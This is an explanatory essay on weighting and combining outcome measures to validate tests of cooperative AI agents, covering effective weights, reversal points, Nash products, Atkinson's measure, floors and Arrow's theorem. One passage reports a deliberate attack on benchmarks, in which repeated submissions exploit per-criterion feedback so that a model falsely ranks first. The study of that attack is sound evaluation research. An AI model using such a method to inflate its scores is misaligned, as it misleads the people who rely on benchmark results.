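The nominal weight is the number by which the evaluator multiplies an outcome. The effective weight is the share of the composite's variance that the outcome in fact supplies. To calculate it, she multiplies the outcome's weight by its covariance with the composite, then divides by the composite's variance:

effective weight of outcome *i* = *w*ᵢ(**Rw**)ᵢ / **w**′**Rw**

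With equal weights, the covariance is the sum of the outcome's row in **R**. For cash overages it is 1 + 0.94 + 0.24 − 0.01 − 0.03 = 2.14, which is 26.5% of 8.08.

| Criterion | Nominal share | Effective share |
|---|---|---|
| Cash overages | 20% | 26.5% |
| Cash shortages | 20% | 26.7% |
| Number of overages and shortages | 20% | 20.5% |
| Supervisor's rating | 20% | 14.5% |
| Customer complaints | 20% | 11.8% |

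The two cash amounts together supply 53% of the variance instead of 40%. A teller with high overages usually has high shortages too, so the two amounts push the total in the same direction, while the other criteria partly cancel out. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) criticizes the common belief that standardizing outcomes and adding them up makes each contribute equally. This is true only in special cases, such as when all the outcomes are uncorrelated.

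The supervisors who divided up the points also ended up with different weights than they intended. They gave ratings and complaints 27 points out of 100, but those two criteria account for only 11% of the variance in their composite.

Published indices have the same problem. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, examined six, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. They measured each variable's importance with a related statistic, the correlation ratio, and often found it very different from the importance the index's developers declared. In many cases, the correlations among the variables meant that no set of nonnegative weights would have produced the declared importance.

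A mismatch between nominal and effective weights is sometimes justified. If every dollar over or short costs the bank the same amount, the bank should count every dollar, however closely the two criteria are correlated. Schmidt and Kaplan's economic composite works this way. But it is a mistake to assume that two outcomes with equal nominal weights have equal influence on the ranking. An evaluator can prevent this mistake by publishing both kinds of weight.

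### When two outcomes measure the same thing

Double counting is a mistake, however, when two criteria measure the same loss. Suppose an evaluator of AI agents lists "promises broken" and "contracts breached" as separate outcomes, but her records count nearly the same events under both. Her composite then gives breaches twice the weight she intended.

When a benchmark averages many tasks, its designer could favor one kind of model by adding more tasks that such models do well on. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) proposes a remedy. The designer first chooses a measure of how similar two tasks are. A formula then sets the weights so that similar tasks share weight, and adding a task close to an existing one leaves the weights of dissimilar tasks almost unchanged.

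Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that no weighting rule can meet all three of these demands: a group of near-copies should have exactly the total weight that a single task would have had, tasks in symmetrical positions should get equal weights, and nearly identical tasks should get nearly equal weights. They therefore let near-copies share only some of their weight.

A simple version of the idea is to treat the tellers' overages and shortages as one criterion and give each of them half of that criterion's weight. Their combined effective share then falls from 53% to 25%, and the test's validity changes from −0.16 to −0.22. Counting four criteria instead of five therefore changes the validity about as much as switching between some of Dailey's weighting schemes.

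No formula can decide whether to count shortages and overages as one outcome. If a shortage is the bank's loss and an overage is usually a customer's, they harm different people even when they occur together, and a bank that cares about both has reason to keep both at full weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the measure of similarity to the designer. For outcomes of cooperation, that measure should depend on whether two records describe the same gain or loss to the same party. A high correlation is only a reason to check whether they do.

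### A cooperation test with conflicting outcomes

In this invented example, a cooperation test has validity coefficients of 0.40 for joint surplus, 0.25 for fairness of the split, 0.35 for dispute avoidance and −0.20 for outsider welfare. The four outcomes are correlated with each other, unlike those in the first section's example.

| | Surplus | Fairness | Disputes avoided | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
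| Surplus | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Fairness | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Disputes avoided | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Outsiders | −0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | 1 |

With equal weights, the validities add up to 0.80 and the table's entries add up to 4.6, so the composite's validity is 0.80 / √4.6 = 0.37. That is respectable for a test, and an evaluator who looked no further could say that the composite weights outsiders the same as everything else.

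Outsider welfare accounts for only 6.5% of the composite's variance. Agents that do well on surplus and disputes tend to harm outsiders, so the other outcomes cancel most of what outsider welfare adds to the composite. At a nominal weight of 0.5, its effective weight would be slightly negative. Agents with higher composite scores would then be somewhat worse for outsiders, even though the composite counts outsiders' gains in an agent's favor.

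The conflict between outsider welfare and the other three outcomes also makes the test look more valid. If outsider welfare were uncorrelated with them, the composite's validity would be lower, at 0.80 / √6 = 0.33. Negative correlations between outcomes reduce the spread of the agents' totals but leave the test's covariance with the total unchanged, so the test correlates more strongly with the total.

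Adding a redundant measure of surplus further reduces the effective weight of outsider welfare. Suppose the evaluator adds a second measure of surplus that turns out to be an exact copy of the first. The composite's validity rises from 0.37 to 0.42, although the agents and the test are unchanged, and the effective weight of outsider welfare falls just below zero.

In the table, the weight on outsiders varies, while the other three outcomes each keep a weight of 1. The intervals assume 40 independent agents and weights fixed in advance.

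| Weight on outsiders | Outsiders' effective share | Validity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.45 | 0.16 to 0.67 |
| 1 | 6.5% | 0.37 | 0.07 to 0.61 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.24 | −0.08 to 0.51 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.13 | −0.19 to 0.42 |
| 5 | 93% | 0.00 | −0.31 to 0.31 |

The outsiders' effective share of the variance rises quickly between weights of 1 and 3. To supply a quarter of the variance, outsiders need a weight of about 1.55, which gives a validity of 0.30.

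### Reversal points

In this example, the validity changes sign when the weight on outsiders reaches 5. That is the reversal point, the weight at which a conclusion changes. The composite's validity is zero when the top of the formula is zero, so the evaluator can find the point by solving 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.35 − 0.20*w* = 0. In general:

reversal point for outcome *k* = −(weighted sum of the other validities) / (validity for *k*)

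The correlations among the outcomes affect the size of the composite's validity but not its sign, so a reader who has only the separate coefficients can still find the weight at which the sign reverses. If the formula gives a negative weight, no positive weight on that outcome will reverse the sign.

A weight of 5 is hard to judge in standardized units, which is one reason to publish the standard deviations. Suppose the standard deviation across agents is $200 per deal for joint surplus and $100 for outsider welfare. With equal standardized weights, an outsider's dollar counts twice as much as a party's dollar. At the reversal point, it counts ten times as much, so a $100 loss to outsiders offsets a $1,000 gain in surplus. Someone would have to weight outsiders that heavily before the test became useless to them.

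The weights can also change conclusions other than the sign. With 40 agents, the result stops being significant when the weight on outsiders reaches about 1.5, well below the weight of 5 at which the sign reverses. The choice between two tests may also change. Suppose a rival test has coefficients of 0.20, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.10 for the same four outcomes. At equal weights its composite validity is 0.30, so the original test looks better. The two tests share the same **R**, so only the numerators of their formulas differ. These are equal when 1.00 − 0.20*w* = 0.55 + 0.10*w*, so *w* = 1.5. Anyone who puts more weight than that on outsiders should choose the rival, which will give them a higher composite score and less harm to outsiders.

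A reversal point is also an estimate, and often an imprecise one. With 40 agents, the 95% interval for the coefficient of −0.20 runs from −0.48 to 0.12. If the coefficient were −0.48 and the others stayed the same, the reversal point would be 2.1 instead of 5, and if it were positive, there would be no reversal point. With 400 agents, the same calculation gives reversal points from about 3.4 to 9.6. An evaluator with a small sample should report the range of possible reversal points next to the estimate.

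### What an evaluator should publish

The evaluator should publish the separate validity coefficients, the correlations among the outcomes, the standard deviations and the number of agents. Readers can then calculate the validity of any weighted sum and the interval around it. The function *composite_r_matrix* in the free statistics package psychmeta applies the formula to a correlation matrix and a list of weights. It also handles composite predictors, such as a weighted average of scores from several games.

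Standardizing gives every outcome the same spread, so the outcome with the largest spread doesn't dominate the sum. It also removes real differences in spread, which readers can restore by multiplying the weight they put on one unit of each outcome by that outcome's standard deviation. For example, if a regulator counts every dollar equally and considers only surplus and outsider welfare, the standardized weights are 200 and 100, or 2 to 1, and the composite's validity is 0.33.

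She should calculate all the correlations on the same agents. If some pairs of outcomes come from different samples, the table can become inconsistent, and the formula may require the square root of a negative number. Dailey avoided this by including only tellers with complete records.

The report should also include the direction of each outcome. If a reader of Dailey's data reversed the supervisors' ratings again by mistake, the equal-weight validity would change from −0.16 to 0.03, and the test would seem to predict nothing. The same mistake could easily happen with disputes between AI agents, which one study may report as a dispute rate and another as dispute avoidance.

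The formula works only for weighted sums. A rule that multiplies outcomes or sets a minimum needs each agent's scores, so it is better to publish those as well where confidentiality allows.

### Reporting a range of weights

Few readers will do the calculation themselves, so the evaluator should also show results for several sets of weights. Recent AI benchmarks include similar comparisons for model rankings, which can help the evaluator choose which sets to include.

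Recomputing a composite with equal weights is not enough to show that its results hold under other weights, because this tests very little if the published weights are already close to equal. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) scores 37 language models on how well they imitate people answering surveys, using a composite of five components. The ranking under equal weights correlated at 0.99 with the published one, but the correlation fell to 0.50 when the researchers counted only two of the components. The weights also affected one of the paper's main comparisons, between the best language model and a simple statistical model fitted to other respondents. The two were about level under the published weights, but the language model was clearly ahead under weights that favored its strengths.

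Rankings don't always depend much on the weights. *FinTrace* (2026) tests 13 models on financial tasks with nine metrics. A language model judges six of the metrics, so those six have 67% of the nominal weight in a plain average. Reducing their share to 50% only swapped two models in the middle of the ranking. As Dunnette's argument implies, weights matter little when outcomes are highly correlated, but an evaluator cannot assume that the four outcomes of cooperation are.

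The most useful reports show which findings stay the same when the weights change. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a benchmark of how models adjust their language to a prompt, the same four models took the top four places under every composite rule the researchers tried, but the order of the top three depended on the weights. *LivingArena* (2026), in which models question each other, varies the weight on asking relative to answering from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25 and lists the top five models at each step. GPT-5.5 is first at every step, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview is second when only answers count and fifth at all the other steps.

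For the invented cooperation test, a report in this style could be short:

- The test predicts surplus, fairness and dispute avoidance, and its coefficient for outsider welfare is negative.
- At equal weights, the composite's validity is 0.37, of which outsider welfare supplies 6.5% of the criterion's variance.
- The validity remains positive until the weight on outsiders reaches 5, but with 40 agents it is significant only up to about 1.5.
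- Across all nonnegative weights, the validity ranges from −0.20 to 0.46.

The final line requires no judgment about which weights are reasonable. If both ends were clearly positive, the test would be useful with any choice of weights, and the choice would affect only how useful it is.

### Choosing weights after seeing the results

With these figures, an evaluator who picks the weights after seeing the results could report any validity from −0.20 to 0.46.

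Even an honest evaluator would be misled, because the weights that look best partly reflect chance. Suppose a test predicts nothing, the four outcomes are independent, and she has 40 agents. Some of the four coefficients will be positive by luck. If she picks the nonnegative weights that give the highest composite validity, that validity will average about 0.19, and it will be significantly positive about 16% of the time, compared with 2.5% for weights fixed in advance. The usual interval is not adjusted for this search.

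She can avoid the problem and still look at some of her data first. The outcomes' standard deviations and their correlations with one another don't involve the test scores, so she can calculate the effective weights, notice that outsiders supply only 6.5%, and adjust the nominal weights before she opens the test file. She should label any weights she chooses after that as exploratory.

Letting every reader choose weights raises a similar problem when developers use the results to build their next model. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies a benchmark with a fixed, hidden set of test questions. Developers submit one model after another, and users can ask which is best under any weights they like. If there were only one ranking, developers would learn something only when a model set a new record. Because users can choose the weights, far more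 models rank first under at least one weighting, and developers learn a little more about the hidden questions from each such result.

Allouah and Duchi prove that, for any fixed number of criteria, the number of test questions needed in the worst case grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But adding criteria increases the number of questions exponentially, until it grows with the square root of the number of submissions. For a million submissions, ignoring constants, logarithmic growth means about 14 questions and square-root growth means 1,000.

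They also attacked four real benchmarks with between five and ten criteria. Their program submitted thousands of "routers", each of which used a random rule to choose which of two existing models would answer each question. It kept the rules that looked good based on the feedback and combined them by majority vote into a final router. One version of the feedback showed only new records on the overall score, while the other showed the separate scores of any router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every criterion.

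| Feedback | Final router first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones |
|---|---|
| New records on one overall score | 48.5% of trials |
| Separate scores on each criterion | 95.2% of trials |

The final router never came first on the fresh questions, so all of these wins were false. But this was a deliberate attack with at least 2,048 submissions per benchmark, and Allouah and Duchi say it is still unknown how often the problem arises in ordinary development. It doesn't arise in a one-time validation study, because nobody adjusts the agents in response to the results and then measures them again on the same data.

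An evaluator who tests new agents every few months runs a greater risk of misleading results if she keeps using the same negotiations. Developers can tune their agents to the published outcomes, and some agents will score well by chance under somebody's weights. Hiding the separate coefficients would reduce this risk, but buyers and regulators need them to apply their own weights. It is better to publish the coefficients and write new negotiations, with new counterparts, for each round.

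## Adding, multiplying, setting floors or ranking

A weighted sum is a compensatory rule, meaning a high value on one outcome can make up for a low value on another. Changing the weights changes how much surplus it takes to make up for harm to outsiders, but a large enough surplus always will. Other ways of combining outcomes limit such trades or forbid some.

The valve contract shows how much the choice of rule can matter. The manufacturer's agent, A, gained $900,000 for the manufacturer and $100,000 for the supplier, but cost the smaller company $300,000. The alternative agent, B, would have gained $500,000 for the manufacturer and $350,000 for the supplier without harming anyone. A hypothetical third agent, C, would have gained $450,000 for each of them and cost the smaller company $250,000. The table compares the three agents, in thousands of dollars.

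| Rule | A | B | C | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two parties' gains | 1,000 | 850 | 900 | A |
| Product of the two parties' gains | 90,000 | 175,000 | 202,500 | C |
| Smaller of the two parties' gains | 100 | 350 | 450 | C |
| Sum for all three firms | 700 | 850 | 650 | B |
| Largest sum for the parties, if outsiders lose nothing | Rejected | 850 | Rejected | B |

The product and the minimum favor C because the supplier does best under it. Neither accounts for the smaller company, because both use only the two parties' gains.

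### Weighted sums

If a dollar lost by the smaller company counts as much as *w* dollars gained by the parties, A is worth 1,000 − 300*w* and B is worth 850. A scores higher when *w* is below 0.5. At any such weight, the rule also allows a contract that costs outsiders $300 million if the parties gain enough.

When outcomes are added into one score, the exchange rate between them stays the same however much of each there already is. In *Add or multiply?*, a tutorial on ranking options by several criteria, Tofallis (2014) points out that people rarely value things this way. Someone who works eight hours a day for $50 an hour would probably want more than $50 to work a twentieth hour in the same day.

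A weighted sum can also make it impossible for a balanced option to win. Suppose three agents are scored on surplus and fairness, and they get (9, 1), (1, 9) and (4, 4). With any nonnegative weights that add up to 1, at least one of the lopsided agents scores 5 or more, while the balanced agent scores 4. Multiplying the scores instead gives 9, 9 and 16, so the balanced agent wins. Tofallis cites an account of a Polish law that made the organizers of public tenders disclose more about their weights. The organizers found they had to accept either the cheapest and worst offer or the best and most expensive one.

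A sum also needs a common unit, or weights that convert one unit into another. Analysts often try to create a common unit by rescaling the data, but the method of rescaling can determine the result. In an example that Tofallis takes from an earlier textbook, one candidate scores 9 and 3 on two attributes and another scores 1 and 8, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

| How the analyst rescales each attribute | First candidate | Second candidate |
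|---|---|---|
| Divide by the largest value | 0.625 | 0.644 |
| Divide by the total | 0.524 | 0.476 |

The winner changes because the weights mean different things in the two rows. Dividing by the largest value makes one unit of the second attribute worth 1.69 units of the first, while dividing by the total makes it worth 1.36. So an evaluator who asks a regulator for weights has to explain what a unit of each outcome is before the regulator answers.

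### Products and Nash's bargaining solution

When a score multiplies outcomes, the exchange rate between them depends on how much of each there is. Under agent A's contract, where the manufacturer has nine times as much as the supplier, an extra dollar for the supplier makes up for a loss of about nine dollars to the manufacturer, compared with about one dollar under an equal split.

The best-known product comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, who asked what two rational people of equal bargaining skill should each expect from a deal. With *u* for a party's payoff and *b* for its baseline, as before, the Nash product is:

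(*u*₁ − *b*₁) × (*u*₂ − *b*₂)

Nash derived this formula from three assumptions: the two would never settle on a deal if another would make both better off, they would gain equally if their positions were symmetrical, and removing deals they would not have chosen would leave their choice unchanged. Only the deal with the largest product of gains satisfies all three.

To prove this, Nash rescales each party's utility so that the deal with the largest product gives each of them 1. The gains from any available deal then add up to at most 2. If a deal's gains added up to more, the parties could mix it by lottery with the deal at (1, 1), and some mixture would have a product above 1. All the available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set in which no total exceeds 2. In that set, the first two conditions select (1, 1). Removing the extra deals leaves the original set, and by the third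 condition the choice is still (1, 1).

The product needs a true zero, which Nash places at the outcome without cooperation, but it doesn't need a common unit. In the earlier example of two deals worth 6 and 2 or 3 and 4 to a buyer and a seller, doubling the seller's payoffs changed which deal had the larger total. The two deals' products remain equal, at 12 before the doubling and 24 after it. When the parties can pay each other in money and value each dollar equally, maximizing the product gives them equal profits, so Nash's solution for the valve contract would give each party $500,000 if the total stayed at $1 million.

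An evaluator can apply the same idea to outcomes instead of parties by raising each outcome to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. If surplus has a weight of 2, a 1% increase in surplus raises the composite by about 2%. But she can't use the standardized outcomes from the previous section, because the average agent scores zero on them and many of the values are negative.

Losses to outsiders cause the same problem. If two outsiders lose $100,000 and $200,000, the product of their changes is positive, and doubling both losses makes it four times as large. To avoid this, the evaluator could multiply by the share of its profit that each outsider keeps. Agent A's contract costs the smaller company $300,000, so if that company normally earns $1 million, it keeps 0.7 of its profit. A company that normally earns $10 million would keep 0.97 after the same loss, so a given loss lowers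 the score less when the outsider is more profitable. The whole score also falls to zero if any outsider's profit does, however well everyone else fares.

Tofallis suggests a way to choose between adding and multiplying. The evaluator asks the person who will use the composite how much extra surplus would justify one more dollar of harm to outsiders. If the answer stays the same across the whole range of outcomes in the data, adding is appropriate. If it doesn't, the evaluator asks what percentage increase in surplus would justify a 1% increase in harm, and multiplies if that answer stays the same across the range. If neither answer does, neither rule matches what the person wants.

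The choice between adding and multiplying may make little practical difference. Tofallis multiplied four measures for each of 83 British business schools and compared the ranking with a published one that used a sum. Schools moved by less than one place on average.

### Atkinson's measure

A product has one built-in level of concern for imbalance. The measure that the economist Tony Atkinson proposed in 1970 lets the user choose the level. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, explains it through an imaginary judge who is asked what equal income for everyone would be as good as the actual, unequal incomes. Atkinson's measure, *A*, is the proportion by which that income falls short of the average. For gains *y*₁ to *y*ₙ with an average of *ȳ*:

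*A* = 1 − [(1/*n*) Σ *y*ᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / *ȳ*

The parameter ε is the judge's aversion to inequality. At ε = 1 the formula would require dividing by zero, so the geometric mean, (*y*₁ × … × *y*ₙ)^(1/*n*), replaces the part before the slash.

Atkinson explained ε with a leaky bucket. A judge takes a dollar from a richer person and carries it to a poorer one, but some of it leaks out on the way. The more averse the judge is to inequality, the larger the leak she will accept. If one person has twice as much as the other, a judge with ε = 1 accepts the transfer as long as at least 50 cents arrives. The table shows the measure for agent A's split of $900,000 and $100,000.

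| ε | Equal gain that would be as good | *A* | What must reach the supplier per dollar taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | 0 | $1.00 |
| 0.5 | $400,000 | 0.20 | $0.33 |
| 1 | $300,000 | 0.40 | $0.11 |
| 2 | $180,000 | 0.64 | $0.01 |
| Very large | Close to $100,000 | Close to 0.80 | Close to nothing |

The rule ranks contracts by their sum when ε = 0, by their product when ε = 1, and by their minimum when ε is very large. One parameter covers three of the rules in the first table, and an evaluator can report the value of ε at which the ranking reverses. Counting only the two parties, agent A's contract ranks above B's until ε reaches about 0.39.

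The measure needs a common unit and a true zero, and it doesn't work with losses. If ε is 1 or more, one party with no gain makes *A* equal to 1, whatever the others gain. Doubling everyone's gains leaves *A* unchanged, so using *A* without surplus has the same weakness as using the Gini coefficient without it. Multiplying the average gain by (1 − *A*) combines the two and gives the equal gain in the table. If *A* rises from 0.25 to 0.30, the average gain has to rise by about 7% to keep the equal gain the same.

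Creedy points out that the Gini coefficient also contains a value judgment, since it in effect weights incomes by rank, but that people who report it rarely mention this. Atkinson's measure requires them to choose a value for ε, so they can hardly avoid mentioning the judgment.

### Minimums, floors and strict priority

The minimum counts only the worst-off party's gain, so gains of $100,000 each score the same as gains of $100,000 and $10 million. It also requires more from the data than a sum does, because the evaluator must be able to tell whether one party's gain is lower than another's.

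She could instead score each agent by the lowest of its four outcomes, but random error would then lower the score. If an agent is exactly average on all four standardized outcomes, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, its score will average about −0.5. An identical agent that she observed in four times as many negotiations would average about −0.26.

A floor is a minimum on one outcome that no result on the others can offset. The evaluator rejects every agent below it and ranks the rest by another rule, as in the last row of the first table. She only has to choose a threshold, so she doesn't have to convert harm into surplus. Some legal tests also use floors.

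But a floor treats agents just above and just below it very differently. If it allows an average loss to outsiders of $50 per deal, an agent that causes a $49 loss passes and one that causes a $51 loss fails, however much surplus the second creates. Measurement error matters most for agents near the floor. If the standard error is $10, an agent with a true average loss of $40 fails about 16% of the time, and one with a true average loss of $60 passes equally often. If wrongly approving an agent is the worse mistake, the evaluator can require the whole confidence interval for the average loss to be below $50.

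Strict priority goes further than a floor by ranking agents on outsider welfare first and using surplus only to break ties. With outcomes in dollars, exact ties almost never happen, so surplus would hardly ever affect the ranking. Most people who say that avoiding harm comes first probably want a floor, which uses surplus to rank all the agents that are safe enough.

To validate a test against a floor, the evaluator can report how many high scorers and how many low scorers meet the floor. If 12 of the 20 high scorers meet it and 17 of the 20 low scorers do, a buyer can see the risk of choosing by test score. The correlation between test score and surplus among the agents that meet the floor is also useful, but it describes only those agents.

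### The rules inside GlobalScore

Published scores often mix several of these rules. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 tasks in which AI buyers and sellers negotiate over products, meals, taxi rides and apartments. They bargain over price and other terms, such as delivery time or lease length. Changing the price only shifts money between the two sides, but the other terms can create surplus when one side cares about them more than the other does.

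The benchmark's main measure is GlobalScore. For a valid deal in round *t*:

GlobalScore = 0.99^(*t*−1) × (10 + 80*Q* + 10)

*Q* is four times the product of the two parties' gains, each divided by the largest joint surplus any deal could have produced, so it is a Nash product on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the two tens rewards reaching a deal and the other is an efficiency bonus, but every valid deal receives both, so together they are a single bonus of 20. If the parties fail to agree within 20 rounds, they score −15 × (1 − 0.99¹⁹), or about −2.6.

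| Outcome | *Q* | GlobalScore |
|---|---|---|
| Full surplus, split equally, in round 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Full surplus, split 80/20, in round 1 | 0.64 | 71.2 |
| 80% of the surplus, split equally, in round 1 | 0.64 | 71.2 |
| Full surplus, all to one party, in round 1 | 0 | 20 |
| No gain for either party, in round 1 | 0 | 20 |
| A deal that leaves one party a cent worse off | None | −2.6 |
| Deadlock after 20 rounds | None | −2.6 |

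The second and third rows contain the main judgment about fairness. If the full surplus is $1,000, GlobalScore rates gains of $800 and $200 the same as gains of $400 each, so the equal split offsets the loss of a fifth of the total. Some people would think this gives fairness too much weight, and others too little.

The bonus for any deal also reflects a judgment. Liu and colleagues included it because a plain product can't distinguish a poor deal from no deal. But it gives 20 points to a deal in which one party gains nothing, 22.6 more than a deadlock gets. Suppose two agents negotiate equally well in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, one walks away and the other signs a first-round deal that gives its owner nothing. The second agent's average will be about 2.3 points higher.

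GlobalScore also sets a floor by counting a deal as a failure if it leaves either party worse off than no deal. If one party's gain falls from zero to a cent below zero, the score drops from 20 to −2.6. The discount for time is smaller. Each extra round lowers the score by 1%, so a deal in the last round keeps 83% of its score.

The formula doesn't count gains or losses to anyone outside the deal. If $1 million was the most the two valve firms could have gained, agent A's contract has a *Q* of 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. If it was agreed in the second round, it would score 0.99 × 48.8 = 48.3, whether the smaller company lost $300,000 or nothing. None of the five models that Liu and colleagues tested had an average score that high.

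| Model | GlobalScore | Sum of gains | Product | Minimum | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.3 | 0.54 | 0.075 | 0.148 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.6 | 0.41 | 0.060 | 0.119 | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.8 | 0.43 | 0.064 | 0.126 | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 25.1 | 0.35 | 0.043 | 0.083 | 5.7% |
| InternVL3-38B | 22.9 | 0.29 | 0.044 | 0.085 | 8.2% |

GPT-5.4 is ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on GlobalScore but behind it on the sum, the product and the minimum. Liu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5.4's lower timeout rate, but timeouts explain only about half of it. Since 80*Q* is 320 times the product, Claude's higher product should have put it about 320 × 0.004 = 1.3 points ahead. It finished 0.8 points behind, a difference of about 2.1 points. Claude's additional timeouts account for about 0.044 × 22.6 = 1.0 point. Much of the rest probably comes from the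 discount for time, because Claude averaged 6.6 rounds and GPT-5.4 averaged 4.5.

Neither order is well established. When Liu and colleagues ran the benchmark three times, GPT-5.4 averaged 35.4 with a standard deviation of 1.2, and Claude averaged 34.9 with a standard deviation of 1.0. Each model's scores therefore varied by more than the 0.5-point gap between their averages.

The larger gaps appear under every rule. Gemini ranks first in all four columns of scores, and the two models with public weights, Qwen and InternVL, always rank below the other three. But how the evaluator measures gains can matter as much as how she combines them. When Liu and colleagues rescored the same deals on the assumption that improvements in the non-price terms have diminishing value, Claude's product of 0.071 was higher than Gemini's 0.068.

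Separate results are also more informative here than any of the composites. Claude's deals came close to the largest possible surplus 21.2% of the time, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4. When Liu and colleagues counted only those deals that also had a reasonably balanced split (for the full surplus, no worse than about 72/28), the rates were 8.5% for Claude and 8.1% for GPT-5.4, because many of Claude's most valuable deals were lopsided.

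### Averaging before or after combining

An evaluator who watches an agent in many negotiations can average each party's gains and then combine the averages, or combine the gains in each negotiation and then average the results. A weighted sum gives the same answer either way. Other rules can give very different answers, for example when the buyer gets the whole surplus in one negotiation and the seller gets it all in the next.

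| | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First negotiation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second negotiation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average first, then combine | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Combine first, then average | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The right order depends on whether the same parties meet each time. If the same two firms meet in both negotiations, they are taking turns, and each ends up with half. Averaging first reflects this. Nash likewise allowed a fair bargain to be a lottery that decides who gains, because he judged the parties' expectations before the draw. But if the agent deals with different firms each time, one firm in each negotiation ends up with nothing, and another firm's gain doesn't help it. The evaluator should then combine the parties' outcomes within each negotiation before averaging.

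Averaging the gains before multiplying them can also lower an agent's score. If an agent splits the full surplus equally in one negotiation and reaches a deadlock in the next, each side's average gain is 0.25, and the product of these averages is 0.06. Multiplying first gives products of 0.25 and 0, which average 0.125. In the AgenticPay results, GPT-5.4's average sum of gains was 0.41, so the product of the two average gains could be at most 0.205² = 0.042. Its published average product is 0.060, which is too high to be the product of the average gains.

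A floor based on an average can also miss rare, large losses. An agent that costs outsiders $30 in every deal causes the same average loss as one that costs them nothing in 99 deals and $3,000 in the hundredth. Both would pass a floor that allows an average loss of up to $50, but the second would fail one that allows a loss of up to $1,000 in any single deal.

The previous section's validity formula doesn't cover these rules. To multiply outcomes, take their minimum or set a floor for each deal, readers need more than each agent's averages. They need the outcomes of every negotiation, with labels that show which ones involved the same parties.

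### Ranking the agents on each outcome

An evaluator who can't defend any common scale may prefer to only rank the agents on each outcome. Ranking requires less from the data than the other rules do.

| Rule | Needs a common unit, or weights that convert units | Needs a true zero |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes | No |
| Nash product | No | Yes |
| Atkinson's measure | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum | Yes | Yes, the same for everyone |
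| Floor | No | No, only a threshold |
| Ranking | No | No |

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) study how to combine such rankings, using results for older models like GPT-4 on exam questions in 57 subjects. They treat each metric, such as accuracy or speed, as a voter. Under pairwise majority, one model ranks above another if it does better on more metrics.

The majorities can go round in a circle. In formal logic, the three metrics ranked three models as follows:

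| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Short answers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 by two metrics to one, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched many combinations of models and metrics, so this doesn't mean that most comparisons produce a cycle.

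Averaging each model's ranks always gives an order, but adding a model can change how two others compare. In high school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until Gordienko and colleagues added a Llama 2 model. It was less accurate than all the others, but faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5. Adding it therefore lowered Claude's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's, and the two swapped places. The researchers found such swaps in 44 of the 57 subjects.

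These are examples of a general problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three options and two voters, no method of turning the voters' rankings into an overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If every voter prefers X to Y, X ranks above Y.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how each voter compares those two.
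- No voter is a dictator, whose preference between any two options always prevails.

Pairwise majority can fail the second condition, and average ranks can fail the fourth. Strict priority fails only the last, because the outcome with priority is a dictator in Arrow's sense. Letting one voter decide an election would be hard to defend, but a regulator may have good reason to let one outcome, such as outsider welfare, settle every comparison.

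Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a sum of dollar amounts, because the sum uses the size of each difference as well as the order. But if scores are rescaled against the other candidates, adding or removing a candidate can again change the order of the rest. In another of Tofallis's examples, dropping the two weakest of five candidates and rescaling the remaining scores reversed the order of the other three. Standardizing outcomes across agents carries the same risk. An evaluator can prevent this by calculating the averages and standard deviations from a reference group of agents and keeping those values when she adds new agents.

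### When majority rankings work

Real rankings are not arbitrary, so the first of Arrow's conditions may ask for more than an evaluator needs. Gordienko and colleagues describe three patterns under which pairwise majority avoids cycles and meets the other conditions:

- **Single-peaked rankings.** The agents fit on a line, and each metric has a favorite point and ranks agents lower the further they are from it in either direction. Negotiating agents might fit on a line from most accommodating to toughest, with dispute avoidance favoring one end and the agent's own gains the other.
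- **Group-separable rankings.** Any set of agents divides into two groups, and every metric places the same group entirely above or entirely below the other. This can happen when some agents are worse than others on everything.
- **Near agreement.** No two metrics disagree about more than one pair of agents.

The guarantees for the first two patterns require an odd number of metrics, but cooperation has four outcomes, which can tie two to two. Counting one outcome twice would avoid ties, and Gordienko and colleagues note that repeating a metric's ranking preserves both patterns. But this doubles that outcome's influence, so an evaluator who uses a ranking still has to choose weights.

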